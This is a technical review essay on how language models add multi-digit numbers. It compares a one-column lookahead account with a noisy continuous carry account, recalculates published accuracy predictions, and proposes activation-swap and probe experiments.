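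The wrong answers don't quite fit the shortcut either. When a model writes 3 as the first digit of 246 + 155, looking one column ahead should still give it the right tens digit, because the units sum to 11, and the answer would be 301. Baeumel and colleagues found that models tend to write 391 instead, which they explain as getting closer to the true total, 401. A simpler explanation could be that the models ignore the carry from the units, which also gives 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, however, a wrong first digit of 4 tends to lead to 400. Inventing a carry from the units would give 408, so some sense of the total's size does seem to affect the later digits here. In both cases the tens digit depends on what the model has already written as well as on the next column.

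### Predictions for random digits

To predict an overall score for two operands, Baeumel and colleagues count the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18. The shortcut is certain for 18 of them and right half the time for the other:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

For four operands, 28 of the 37 possible sums settle the carry:

(28 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) / 37 = 0.878

This calculation treats sums of 0 and 9 as equally likely, but only one of the 100 pairs of digits adds up to 0, while ten add up to 9. With random digits, the tens therefore do not determine the carry in 10 per cent of two-operand sums, about twice the share that Baeumel and colleagues assume. The shortcut should then be right 95 per cent of the time.

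The correction is easy to extend. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, however many digits there are. Since k − 1 of those ten endings leave the carry in doubt, and a coin flip is wrong half the time,

accuracy = 1 − (k − 1)/20, for k from 2 to 10

This gives 85 per cent for four operands. For eleven operands, nine of the ten endings still leave the hundreds digit in doubt, so the accuracy stays at 55 per cent, as for ten. (The published figure of 54 per cent for eleven is a slip, since the formula printed beside it also comes to 55.)

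When the tens digits sum to 9, a model limited to one column of lookahead could also do better than guessing at random by learning which carry is more common. With two operands, the units produce a carry 45 per cent of the time, so always guessing "no carry" is right 55 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy on the hundreds digit would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 95.5 per cent.

The difference is much larger with four operands. The units then send a carry of 0, 1, 2 or 3 in about 7, 53, 38 and 2 per cent of sums. The best guess depends on how the tens column sum ends:

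| Tens column sum ends in | Incoming carry needed to raise the outgoing one | How often that happens | Best guess | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2.1% | Lower carry | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2 or more | 40.1% | Lower carry | 60.0% |
| 9 | 1 or more | 92.9% | Higher carry | 92.9% |

The other seven endings determine the carry, so the overall accuracy is 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.979 + 0.600 + 0.929), or 95.1 per cent. The carry is very uncertain only for sums ending in 8. The next table compares the published predictions with this recalculation, whose figures don't appear in the paper. All figures are percentages for the hundreds digit.

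| Operands | Published prediction | Coin flip, random digits | Likelier carry, random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 90 | 96.6 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | 95.1 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 75 | 94.5 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65 | 93.8 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 55 | 93.1 |

The values in the last column barely fall. With more operands, the range of possible carries grows much faster than their actual spread, although Baeumel and colleagues attribute the failure on many operands to increasingly unpredictable carries. The carries in a sum of n random numbers form a Markov chain, in which each carry depends only on the previous one and on chance. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) describes this chain, whose values run from 0 to n − 1. After many columns, according to *Foulkes Characters, Eulerian Idempotents, and an Amazing Matrix* (2011), the carry has a mean of (n − 1)/2 and a variance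 of (n + 1)/12. For ten numbers, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is just under 1. Even the carry out of the units column is 3, 4 or 5 about 90 per cent of the time.

A model that looked one column ahead and guessed the carry sensibly would therefore get the hundreds digit right in 93 per cent of ten-operand sums. The published predictions decline steeply because they assume that models choose between the two possible carries at random, and Baeumel and colleagues offer no separate evidence for that assumption.

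### Scores above the bound

In the preprint, Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right in 97.1 per cent of two-operand sums without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0 per cent with one. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as almost exactly what the shortcut predicts. But the agreement depends on a predicted accuracy of 97.4 per cent, and Gemma-7B exceeds the corrected prediction of 95 or 95.5 per cent.

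The comparison is slightly less lopsided because Baeumel and colleagues used only two-operand sums with totals up to 999. This limit rules out a carry into the hundreds whenever the hundreds digits sum to 9, so "no carry" is a better guess than usual. If they otherwise drew the sums at random, a model that used only the tens and hundreds digits could score about 96.1 per cent. Over 5,000 sums, chance would typically move that score by 0.3 percentage points. Gemma-7B's scores are still too high to be explained this way, and Gemma-2-9B's are higher, at 98.8 and 99.2 per cent.

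These scores also set a minimum for accuracy on the hard cases. The tens digits sum to 9 in about 10 per cent of the test sums. Even if all the errors Gemma-2-9B made without a solved example were in these sums, it would still have got about 88 per cent of them right, which agrees well with its scores of 94 and 80 per cent on the two hard sets.

Mistral's answers on the two hard sets clearly depended on the units digits, which a one-column model would ignore. Its scores in the published version, 94.0 and 96.2 per cent, are low enough to be consistent with such a model, but other mistakes could also lower the scores.

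The predicted curve is better understood as the expected score of one particular guessing strategy, although Baeumel and colleagues call it an upper bound on the models' accuracy. It is not an upper bound even for models that look only one column ahead, because sensible guessing would take them above it. Gemma-2-9B exceeded the predicted 97.4 per cent in both of its two-operand tests. When the prompt contained a solved example, Gemma-7B also exceeded the curve with more operands, getting the hundreds digit right in 96.5 per cent of three-operand sums (92.8 predicted) and 90.7 per cent of four-operand sums (87.8 predicted).

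### From two operands to eleven

For the longer sums, Baeumel and colleagues generated 5,000 problems for each number of operands from two to eleven, with every operand between 100 and 899. The preprint includes the accuracy for each digit, and the table shows the results in per cent for prompts without a solved example.

| Operands | Hundreds digit, Mistral-7B | Hundreds digit, Gemma-7B | Units digit, Mistral-7B | Units digit, Gemma-7B | Whole answer, Mistral-7B | Whole answer, Gemma-7B |
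|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| 3 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 64.0 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 32.9 | 21.3 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 43.6 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Llama-3-8B stayed accurate with more operands, but its accuracy also fell. It got 99.2 per cent of whole answers right with two operands, 59.5 per cent with four and 0.9 per cent with eleven.

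Accuracy on the hundreds digit falls as operands are added, and Mistral's scores are roughly 5 to 13 points below the published predictions for the table's sums of three to six operands. This match is weak evidence for the shortcut, because almost anything that makes longer sums harder would also lower accuracy, and because the models do far worse than predicted with eight or more operands. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums of that length in training.

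Errors in the units digit are a bigger problem for the explanation. No carry enters the units column, so limited lookahead predicts no errors there. Yet with four operands, Mistral got the units digit wrong in 36 per cent of sums and Gemma-7B in 42 per cent, about twice as often as the hundreds digit. An earlier mistake can make the units digit wrong, as in the answer 400 for 256 + 142, so some of these errors may have begun with a carry, though probably not all. With three operands, Gemma-7B already got the units digit wrong more often than the hundreds digit.

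The comparison with the curve is also complicated because Baeumel and colleagues present their predictions as accuracy on the first digit the model writes. For two operands this is the hundreds digit, because they kept the totals below 1,000. If they drew the operands evenly from 100 to 899, it is usually the thousands digit for three or four operands, because about 89 per cent of three-operand totals and 99 per cent of four-operand totals have four digits.

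None of the operands has a thousands digit, so the answer's thousands digit is the carry out of the hundreds. A model looking one column ahead would examine the hundreds, where the operands' digits run from 1 to 8. In 251 + 613 + 392 + 137 = 1393, for example, the hundreds digits sum to 12. The largest possible incoming carry is 3, which would make 15, so the first digit is 1 whatever the tens are. The next digit depends on the carry from the tens, which sum to 18 and could carry either 1 or 2, depending on the units.

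This hardly changes the coin-flip prediction for four operands, which is still about 85 per cent, but it does change what researchers can infer about the model from a correct first digit. A rough estimate of the total, of the kind Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, will usually give the right thousands digit without any carry. The five test sets concern the carry from the tens into the hundreds, so they don't test this case. Researchers would need new sets in which the hundreds digits alone don't determine the thousands digit.

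### Three digits in one token

Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got every sum right in both hard two-operand sets, so it must have used a two-column lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, where any carry into the first token comes from columns in the second token.

They used three sets of 100 sums, and expected the model to fail when the carry had to come from beyond the hundreds. For the 8B model they report a sharp drop in accuracy on the thousands digit in that set and nowhere else. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

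| Source of the carry into the thousands | Example | Thousands digit correct | Leading digit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748 | 79% | 70% |
| Hundreds | 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156 | 67% | 66% |
| Tens, through hundreds that sum to 9 | 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016 | 48% | 65% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model almost nine times larger looks no further ahead than the smaller one. The drop to 48 per cent fits that conclusion, but the rest of the table makes the drop hard to interpret. The larger model got even the leading digit wrong in 30 per cent of sums without any carries, so something other than carrying was causing errors. Its accuracy on the thousands digit also fell by 12 points when the carry came from the very next column, which should have been easy. With only 100 sums per set, though, a difference of that size could be chance.

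The experiment also lacks a set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and receive no carry, such as 111,382 + 111,614 = 222,996. Without one, the experiment cannot distinguish between Llama ignoring the tens digits and using them unreliably. In the two-operand tests of Mistral and Gemma, the equivalent set showed that the models used the units digits.

"One-digit lookahead" isn't a good description of how Llama adds, even if the model does look only one column past the end of its token. Within a token, it resolved every carry that passed through a 9, so its limit would concern digits it doesn't yet have to write. Training could explain this. The model needs the carries within a token to write the first token of a short sum correctly, while a carry through the hundreds only occasionally changes the first token of a six-digit sum.

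Results from newer models don't settle whether the limit is general. The Olmo 3 models' success on long carry chains seems to count against a general limit, but Dalton pooled direct answers with answers that followed written working, and written working removes the need to look ahead.

### What a swap would need to show

The accuracy tests can show that a digit depends on a column, but not how information from that column reaches the digit. For the published version, Baeumel and colleagues added an intervention on Gemma-2-9B. Just before the model wrote the hundreds digit of a base problem, they replaced the activations of the neurons associated with the tens, in layers 28 to 31, with those from a source problem. In each of 200 pairs, the base problem had no carry and the source problem had one from the tens, as in 347 + 231 = 578 and 347 + 482 = 829.

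If the tens group signals the carry, the base's first digit should change from 5 to 6. On average, the original digit's probability fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8. Almost all the lost probability went to the predicted digit, which is strong evidence that these neurons help bring in a carry from the next column. If the original digit started near 100 per cent, it kept about half its probability, so other parts of the network probably contribute.

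Baeumel and colleagues had obtained a different result in Llama 3 8B, where swapping the tens group usually changed the tens digit and left the hundreds digit unchanged. The two results can both be right because Llama outputs all three digits at once, so its tens neurons are used to produce the tens digit. Gemma outputs only the hundreds digit at this point and uses the tens mainly to find the carry.

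The swap shows that Gemma looks at least one column ahead, but it doesn't rule out a longer lookahead. In the example, the tens digits sum to 7 in the base and 12 in the source, so the units couldn't affect the carry into the hundreds in either sum. Testing whether lookahead stops after one column requires a pair in which the tens digits sum to 9 both times and only the units change, such as 256 + 142 = 398 for the base and 256 + 145 = 401 for the source.

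Gemma-2-9B usually gets both kinds of sum right, so researchers could use this pair to find out how. If swapping the tens group changed the first digit from 3 to 4, the group would contain the resolved carry, which already takes the units into account. If the digit stayed at 3, the group might contain only the tens column sum, and the information from the units would have to reach the first digit in some other way. As a control, researchers could use 256 + 143 = 399 as the source. This changes a units digit without producing a carry, so the first digit should stay at 3.

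Peixu and colleagues swapped attention heads in Mistral and varied how far the carry had to travel. The swaps had much less effect when the carry had to pass through a column, but swapping one head at a time can miss a carry that several heads handle together.

The multiplication study by Satariyan and colleagues offers a better test design for sums with more operands. They matched the column sums and changed the incoming carry by different amounts, and the thousands digit changed by the predicted amount in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. A similar test of lookahead could use 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901 as the base and 186 + 261 + 198 + 254 = 899 as the source. The tens digits sum to 28 in both, but the carry into the hundreds is 3 in the first and 2 in the second. If a model chooses between 8 and 9 at random with equal odds here, no swap between these two sums should change how often it writes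 each digit.

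## A continuous, noisy carry as a rival explanation

The units digits affected the first digit that Mistral and the Gemma models wrote, though unreliably, and one-digit lookahead can't explain why. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues argue that the carry inside a model is a continuous quantity, such as 0.98 or 1.51, which the model rounds down before it writes a digit. Small errors in the carry would then change the digit only when the carry is close to a whole number.

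### The carry potential

Wen and colleagues call this quantity the carry potential, Φ. It adds up the column sums to the right, each weighted by its distance:

Φ_i = t_(i−1)/10 + t_(i−2)/100 + … + t_0/10^i

Rounding it down gives the exact carry:

c_i = floor(Φ_i)

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Adding 23 + 92 + 36 = 151 and moving the decimal point two places left gives the same number. So far this is the column algorithm in another form. It uses every column, and each counts a tenth as much as the column to its left.

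The hypothesis is that the model rounds down a noisy estimate, Φ_i + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f is the fractional part of Φ_i, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(f/σ) + Q((1 − f)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance that the estimate falls below the whole number, which makes the carry 1 too small. The second is the chance that it reaches the next whole number, which makes the carry 1 too large. With σ = 0.05, the chance of an error is 50 per cent at a potential of 1.00, 16 per cent at 1.05, 2 per cent at 1.10 and practically zero at 1.50.

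### Errors near whole numbers

Wen and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers that gives each digit its own token. The model answered 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. They cut off each answer at its first wrong digit, so no mistake in the data could result from an earlier one.

As predicted, off-by-one errors were most common when the potential was near a whole number and least common when it was about midway between two whole numbers. The formula fitted the error rates best with σ at about 0.05, and it accounted for 80 per cent of their variation (R² = 0.80). Two other models gave similar results, though the fit was a little worse. For them, σ was about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers.

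Noise and one-digit lookahead would both produce error peaks near whole-number potentials, so the peaks alone don't favour noise. With three operands, the lookahead rule has to guess when the next column sum ends in 8 or 9, which puts the potential between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2. Guessing would produce wider peaks than noise, though. At a potential of 0.9, guessing would give the wrong carry in about a quarter of random sums, while noise of 0.05 would do so in only 2 per cent. The small fitted noise value is therefore some evidence for noise, but nobody has fitted the lookahead rule to the same errors.

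The fitted noise also explains too few mistakes. In random sums, the fractional part of the potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the formula gives an average error rate of about 0.8σ, or 4 per cent, but Qwen3-4B got 13.7 per cent of its digits wrong. Other kinds of mistake can't account for most of the difference, because 93 per cent of the errors at the fifth digit were off by one. If that share is typical, σ would have to be about 0.16 to produce all the off-by-one errors. Perhaps the noise varies between sums or columns, so that a single value fits the peaks but misses many errors outside them.

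The formula also fails for the units digit. It has no digits to its right, so its potential is exactly 0, and the formula would give a 50 per cent chance of a carry of −1. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first and last digits of an answer don't follow the general pattern.

### Clusters and paths

The idea of a continuous carry came from the arrangement of Qwen's activations. Wen and colleagues took the final layer's activations just before the model wrote the fifth digit and mapped them with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, tends to place similar vectors close together. The map had ten clusters, one for each possible fifth digit. Within each cluster, the sums were separated by incoming carry, so a 4 from a column sum of 4 with no carry lay apart from a 4 from a column sum of 3 and a carry of 1.

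Addition problems whose column sums end in the same digit form a path through neighbouring clusters. For column sums ending in 3, the path starts in the cluster for 3, where there is no carry, then passes through the clusters for 4 (a carry of 1) and 5 (a carry of 2). The potential rises along the path, and mistakes tend to lie in the gaps between clusters.

Mapping methods can create paths that aren't in the data, and principal component analysis showed only the ten clusters. Wen and colleagues therefore measured distances in the original 2,560 dimensions and found the same ordering by potential, except on the paths for column sums ending in 8 or 9. On those paths an extra carry can turn a 9 into a 0, and the path breaks because the clusters for 9 and 0 are far apart. This break wouldn't occur if the model stored the carry separately from the digit, and the error formula doesn't include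 it. The paths may therefore partly reflect how the model arranges the ten digits for output.

The table shows how accurately linear probes read several quantities from the same activations.

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Incoming carry | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
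| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

Under the noise account, most mistakes come from the carry, and the model adds the digits in each column correctly. Wen and colleagues checked the column sums with a more powerful probe, on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong. The probe identified the exact column sum, from 0 to 27, in 89 per cent of cases. Even if it was right every time the model was right, it must have been right for about 79 per cent of the model's wrong digits, so most wrong digits came with a correct column sum.

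The evidence for the carry is harder to interpret because the final layer already contains the digit. Together with the column sum, that digit determines the carry the model must have used. For example, a 4 with a column sum ending in 3 implies a carry of 1. A readable carry could therefore be a by-product of the answer. Activations between the two clusters are also ambiguous, because a model with a yes-or-no carry might assign similar probabilities to carrying and not carrying. It would then give 4 and 5 similar probabilities, and its activation would also fall between the clusters.

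Results from earlier layers give some support to the idea that the carry exists before the output does. The column sum, the potential and the correct digit all became much easier to read at layer 24. With the logit lens, which tests for the output token itself, the digit didn't appear until about layer 30. Carry information also rose more sharply in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, which agrees with Peixu and colleagues' finding that attention heads bring the carry to the answer.

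A continuous carry might also be a sign of incomplete training. Wen and colleagues examined two versions of a small adder from Quirke and colleagues. The partly trained version had paths between clusters and errors near whole numbers, while the fully trained one had more isolated clusters. This fits the sharp step that Quirke and colleagues found in the last MLP of their accurate adders.

### Pushing a 4 towards a 5

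To test whether the model uses the position along a path, Wen and colleagues moved activations along one. They chose column sums ending in 3 and averaged the activations in two groups, one where a carry of 1 gives a 4 and one where a carry of 2 gives a 5. With v as the direction from the first average to the second, they changed the final layer's activation to

h′ = h + αv

and increased the push until the digit flipped. They describe four examples:

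| Potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push (α) that flipped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two sums with potentials close to 2 needed smaller pushes, as a continuous carry predicts. However, the two averages differ in the digit as well as the carry, so v also points from "write 4" to "write 5". Only a normalisation and the output step come after the push, so it may just raise the score of the 5. Any digit that the model only slightly preferred would be easy to flip, whatever made the choice close.

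*Parasite Features* (2026) examines features that change a model's output through spurious pathways. One of its two cases is a search for the carry in two-digit sums in Llama 3.1 8B.

A better test would take v from column sums ending in 3 and apply it to column sums ending in 6. Such a column gives a 7 when the carry is 1. If v represents the carry, pushing along it should turn the 7 into an 8. If v represents the choice between 4 and 5, the 7 should stay or become a 5. Researchers could also intervene around layer 24, before the model has prepared its output. This may not work, since Dalton could read carries in Olmo 3 but couldn't reliably change them.

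### Correcting digits with two probes

If a mistake leaves the column sum intact and puts the potential only slightly on the wrong side of a whole number, the two together might reveal it. Wen and colleagues built a correction method on this idea, using one probe for the last digit of the column sum and another for the potential. For each digit of the answer, the method works as follows:

1. It finds every carry that is possible if the estimated potential is off by no more than a set tolerance.
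2. It keeps the model's digit if the estimated column sum and one of those carries would produce it.
3. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with the last digit of the estimated column sum plus the potential rounded down.

Suppose the column sum ends in 3 and the estimated potential is 1.96. With a tolerance of 0.1, the carry could be 1 or 2, so the method accepts either 4 or 5 and would replace a 6 with a 4.

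With that tolerance, the share of correct digits rose from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent, and that of correct whole answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. With no tolerance, the method fixed more mistakes but also made more correct digits wrong, and only 23.2 per cent of whole answers were right. The activations evidently contain some information that the model doesn't use. But a single probe trained to predict the correct digit did almost as well in Qwen3-4B (89.1 per cent) and better in Qwen3-8B, so the improvement doesn't depend on treating the carry as continuous.

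Wen and colleagues then supplied the true value of one quantity while a probe estimated the other, again with no tolerance.

| Column sum | Carry | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated | Estimated | 86.7% |
| Estimated | True | 96.0% |
| True | Estimated | 90.5% |

Supplying the true carry helped much more than supplying the true column sum, and the researchers conclude that the noisy carry is the main cause of the model's mistakes. The experiment can't establish this, because with no tolerance the model's own digit has no effect on the result. The method keeps that digit only if it equals the one calculated from the probes and otherwise replaces it, so the final digit is always the calculated one. The 96.0 per cent with the true carry is therefore just the accuracy of the column-sum probe, and the 90.5 per cent with the true column sum is the accuracy of the carry estimate. If the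 two made mistakes independently, both would be right 86.9 per cent of the time, very close to the 86.7 per cent in the first row.

The table shows that the carry is harder to read from the final layer than the column sum is. A noisy carry would cause this, but the choice of probe might too. At the fifth digit, a linear probe trained directly on the carry reached 96.8 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for one that estimated the potential and rounded it down.

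### Where the two explanations disagree

A noisy carry also depends on the columns beyond the next one, so the noisy-carry account and the lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues predict different error rates for many ordinary sums. The table compares the two predictions for the hundreds digit.

| Sum | Tens column sum | Potential | Errors under lookahead | Errors with noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
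| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 142 + 256 = 398 | 9 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 145 + 255 = 400 | 9 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 149 + 259 = 408 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 151 + 251 = 402 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |

The noise value comes from a different task, Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers, so the percentages in the last column are only illustrative. The overall pattern doesn't depend on the exact noise value. Under lookahead, all problems whose tens digits add up to 9 are equally hard. With noise, their difficulty depends on the units digits, and some problems whose tens digits add up to 8 or 10 are hard too.

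Baeumel and colleagues' five test sets allow a rough comparison of the noisy carry with the lookahead rule. If the digits within each set are otherwise random, a noisy carry with noise of 0.05 predicts that a model gets the hundreds digit right in 68 per cent of sums like 246 + 155 (with a carry) and 76 per cent of sums like 256 + 142 (without one). The lookahead rule predicts 50 per cent for both. Gemma-2-2B scored 68 and 75 per cent.

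Such close agreement must be partly luck, because the noise value is borrowed. The other models fit less well. Mistral scored 77 per cent on the set with carries and 71 on the other, and Gemma-2-9B scored 94 and 80. Noise of about 0.02 would give roughly the right total for Gemma-2-9B, but split as 81 and 90. Noise with a mean of zero always makes the set with carries harder, because 10 is the most common units sum in that set and puts the potential right on the boundary. To explain these two models, the estimate would also need a bias towards carrying.

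On the three easier sets, noise of 0.05 predicts at most about three errors per 100 sums, too few to test with sets of that size. A new set in which the tens always sum to 10 and the units to between 0 and 3 would be a much better test, because noise of 0.05 predicts errors in roughly a third of those sums, while lookahead predicts none.

Wen and colleagues print a real mistake of a kind that the lookahead rule never makes. In 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060, the model wrote 9 as the seventh digit instead of 8. The digits in the next column are 6, 0 and 1, which sum to 7. Even the largest possible carry, 2, would raise this only to 9, so that column alone rules out a carry. Under the noisy-carry explanation, the potential is 0.899, which gives a 2 per cent chance of a mistake with noise of 0.05. A single example can't decide between the two explanations, but researchers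 could count how many off-by-one errors occur where the next column already settles the carry.

The same count would be useful for larger models. Bie and colleagues found that carry mistakes in models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cluster where the next column's total, including its incoming carry, is 9 or 10. Both explanations predict this, but they differ on which digits lead to the missed carries at a total of 10. Under lookahead, the digits should always sum to 9 and receive a carry. Under a noisy carry with noise of 0.05, the digits should sum to 10 by themselves in about a quarter of these missed carries in long two-number sums.

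### How far ahead a noisy carry reaches

In principle the potential includes every column to the right, but noise hides the distant ones. The sum of three random digits has a standard deviation of about 5, so the next column typically moves the potential by 0.5, the one after it by 0.05, and the third by 0.005. With noise of 0.05, the first effect is ten times the noise, the second equals it, and the third is a tenth of it. The model then effectively looks ahead roughly two columns, and it uses the second unreliably.

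Long carry chains show this limit. Suppose a model is writing the thousands digit of a two-number sum in which the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9. The potential is between 0.990 and 1.008, depending on the units. With noise of 0.05, the chance of a wrong carry is between 42 and 50 per cent, so the model is close to guessing.

Wen and colleagues also fitted the noise for sums of four and five numbers, and found that it grew quickly. The table compares this noise with the typical effect of the digit column two places to the right. The table's last two columns give the average error rates for random digits, calculated from the noise formula and from the lookahead rule with random guessing.

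| Operands | Fitted noise | Typical effect of the second column | Errors from noise | Errors from lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.057 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.064 | 20% | 20% |

With five operands, the noise is about four times as large as the second column's effect, so a noisy model behaves almost like one with a one-column lookahead. The two explanations then predict the same average error rate, so sums of many numbers don't distinguish them well. Two-number sums are a better test because the second column should still have a measurable effect.

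The growth of the noise is unexplained. For a fixed σ, the formula gives the same average error rate for any number of operands, so matching the decline in accuracy requires a different σ for each number of operands. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes less precise when the model has to gather more digits, but they haven't tested this. Under the lookahead rule, a decline does follow from the arithmetic, but only if the model guesses at random.

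## How much of the failure on long sums is due to carries

The lookahead rule and the noisy carry both explain how a model gets a carry wrong, but a model can also get a long sum wrong by misaligning the columns. Bie and colleagues at Google sorted the mistakes of six language models by type. Failed carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while misaligned columns made up most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

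### Sorting the mistakes

The prompt asked for A + B and told the model to write just the answer. The researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums in all. They counted a reply as correct if any number in it was the right answer. Even with this lenient marking, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits.

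Three tests sorted the wrong answers. The column totals in the second test include the incoming carry.

| Type | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The first six digits match the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places | 567900… for 555555 + 123456, as if the first number were 5555550 |
| Close carry | The first wrong digit is 1 too high and the next column totals 9, or 1 too low and the next column totals 10 | An answer in the thirties for 10 + 19 = 29 |
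| Runaway | The answer is at least 50% longer than the correct one | |

Misalignment and close carries together account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, the shares are 77.5, 60.4 and 55.6 per cent. Across all models, 9,347 wrong answers passed only the carry test, 8,081 passed only the misalignment test and 543 passed both. Carries are involved in slightly more than half of the explained errors, although models that make more mistakes count for more in these totals.

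Few of these labels are likely to be due to chance. If a model wrote a digit that was off by 1 in a random column, the mistake would pass the carry test about one time in ten. A random answer would pass the misalignment test about one time in 50,000. But the misalignment test misses errors where a model starts correctly and loses its place halfway, and the carry test misses a dropped carry from a column that totals 15. Some of GPT-5's unexplained errors may be of these kinds.

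It is unclear whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made their mistakes while writing the answer or in hidden reasoning beforehand. Both can reason privately before they reply, even when told to write only the answer. In that reasoning, a model can add from the right and needs no lookahead.

### Losing the column

The size of the shift varies with how a model splits numbers into tokens. When Gemini and Gemma, which seem to use one token per digit, misalign numbers, the shift is usually one place. For GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which seem to group digits in threes, it tends to be three places. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, starting from the left, so a seven-digit number becomes two groups of three and a single digit. It is more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues suggest that tokens of mixed lengths make misalignment worse. However, the models with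 single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help if they are all the same length.

In about 60 per cent of these sums, the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its three-digit groups cover different columns from theirs. In 612345 + 512345 = 1124690, for example, the first operand splits into 612 and 345, while the answer splits into 112, 469 and 0. If grouping causes the misalignment, GPT-5 should do worse on such sums even when the operands' length is a multiple of three.

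The order of the numbers also affects accuracy. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) found in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* that Gemma-2-2b was more accurate when the longer number came first. Swapping the two numbers changes no column sum and no carry, so carrying can't explain the difference. When they misaligned the digits, most of the models that Bie and colleagues tested also answered as if the first number were longer. Bie and colleagues attribute this to the habit of writing the longer number first.

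Sun and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2b uses different circuits for numbers of different lengths. They patched its attention heads one at a time for all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits, then compared which heads mattered. The heads mostly fell into three groups: one for numbers of equal length, one for sums with a single-digit number, and one for the rest. Their abstract contrasts four-digit with eight-digit addition, but adding two four-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers both belong to the first group. The results are better evidence that the model's method depends on the relative length of the numbers than on their absolute length, since relative length affects how the model must line them up.

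In an older experiment, the first obstacle to longer sums was how the models represented position. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained small encoders on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. Encoders that labelled each token with its absolute position got at most 3.1 per cent of six-digit sums right. They also failed on longer numbers when the task was to add each column and ignore carries, so that 99 and 35 gave 24. Encoders that used the distances between tokens succeeded at that task, and the best of them got 98.3 per cent of ordinary 15-digit sums right.

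### What independent carry errors imply

When models do get carries wrong, the errors look much like independent accidents. Bie and colleagues call a column that totals 9 or 10 a close carry, and about a fifth of columns in random sums are of this kind. Suppose a model gets each one wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

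(1 − p)^n

and the probability of exactly i successes before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and kept those that the model either got right or got wrong through a close carry. They set p to match each model's error rate and compared the position of the first error with the formula. The match was closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

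On random sums, independent errors are consistent with a fixed lookahead, even though a fixed lookahead should produce errors in carry chains, because columns that sum to 9 turn up at a steady rate. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed whenever that column summed to 9 would also fail independently at each guess. The table shows how often this model, and one that looked two columns ahead, would get a whole sum right if they did everything else perfectly.

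| Digits per number | One-column lookahead | Two-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 96% |
| 20 | 38% | 92% |
| 50 | 8% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 62% |

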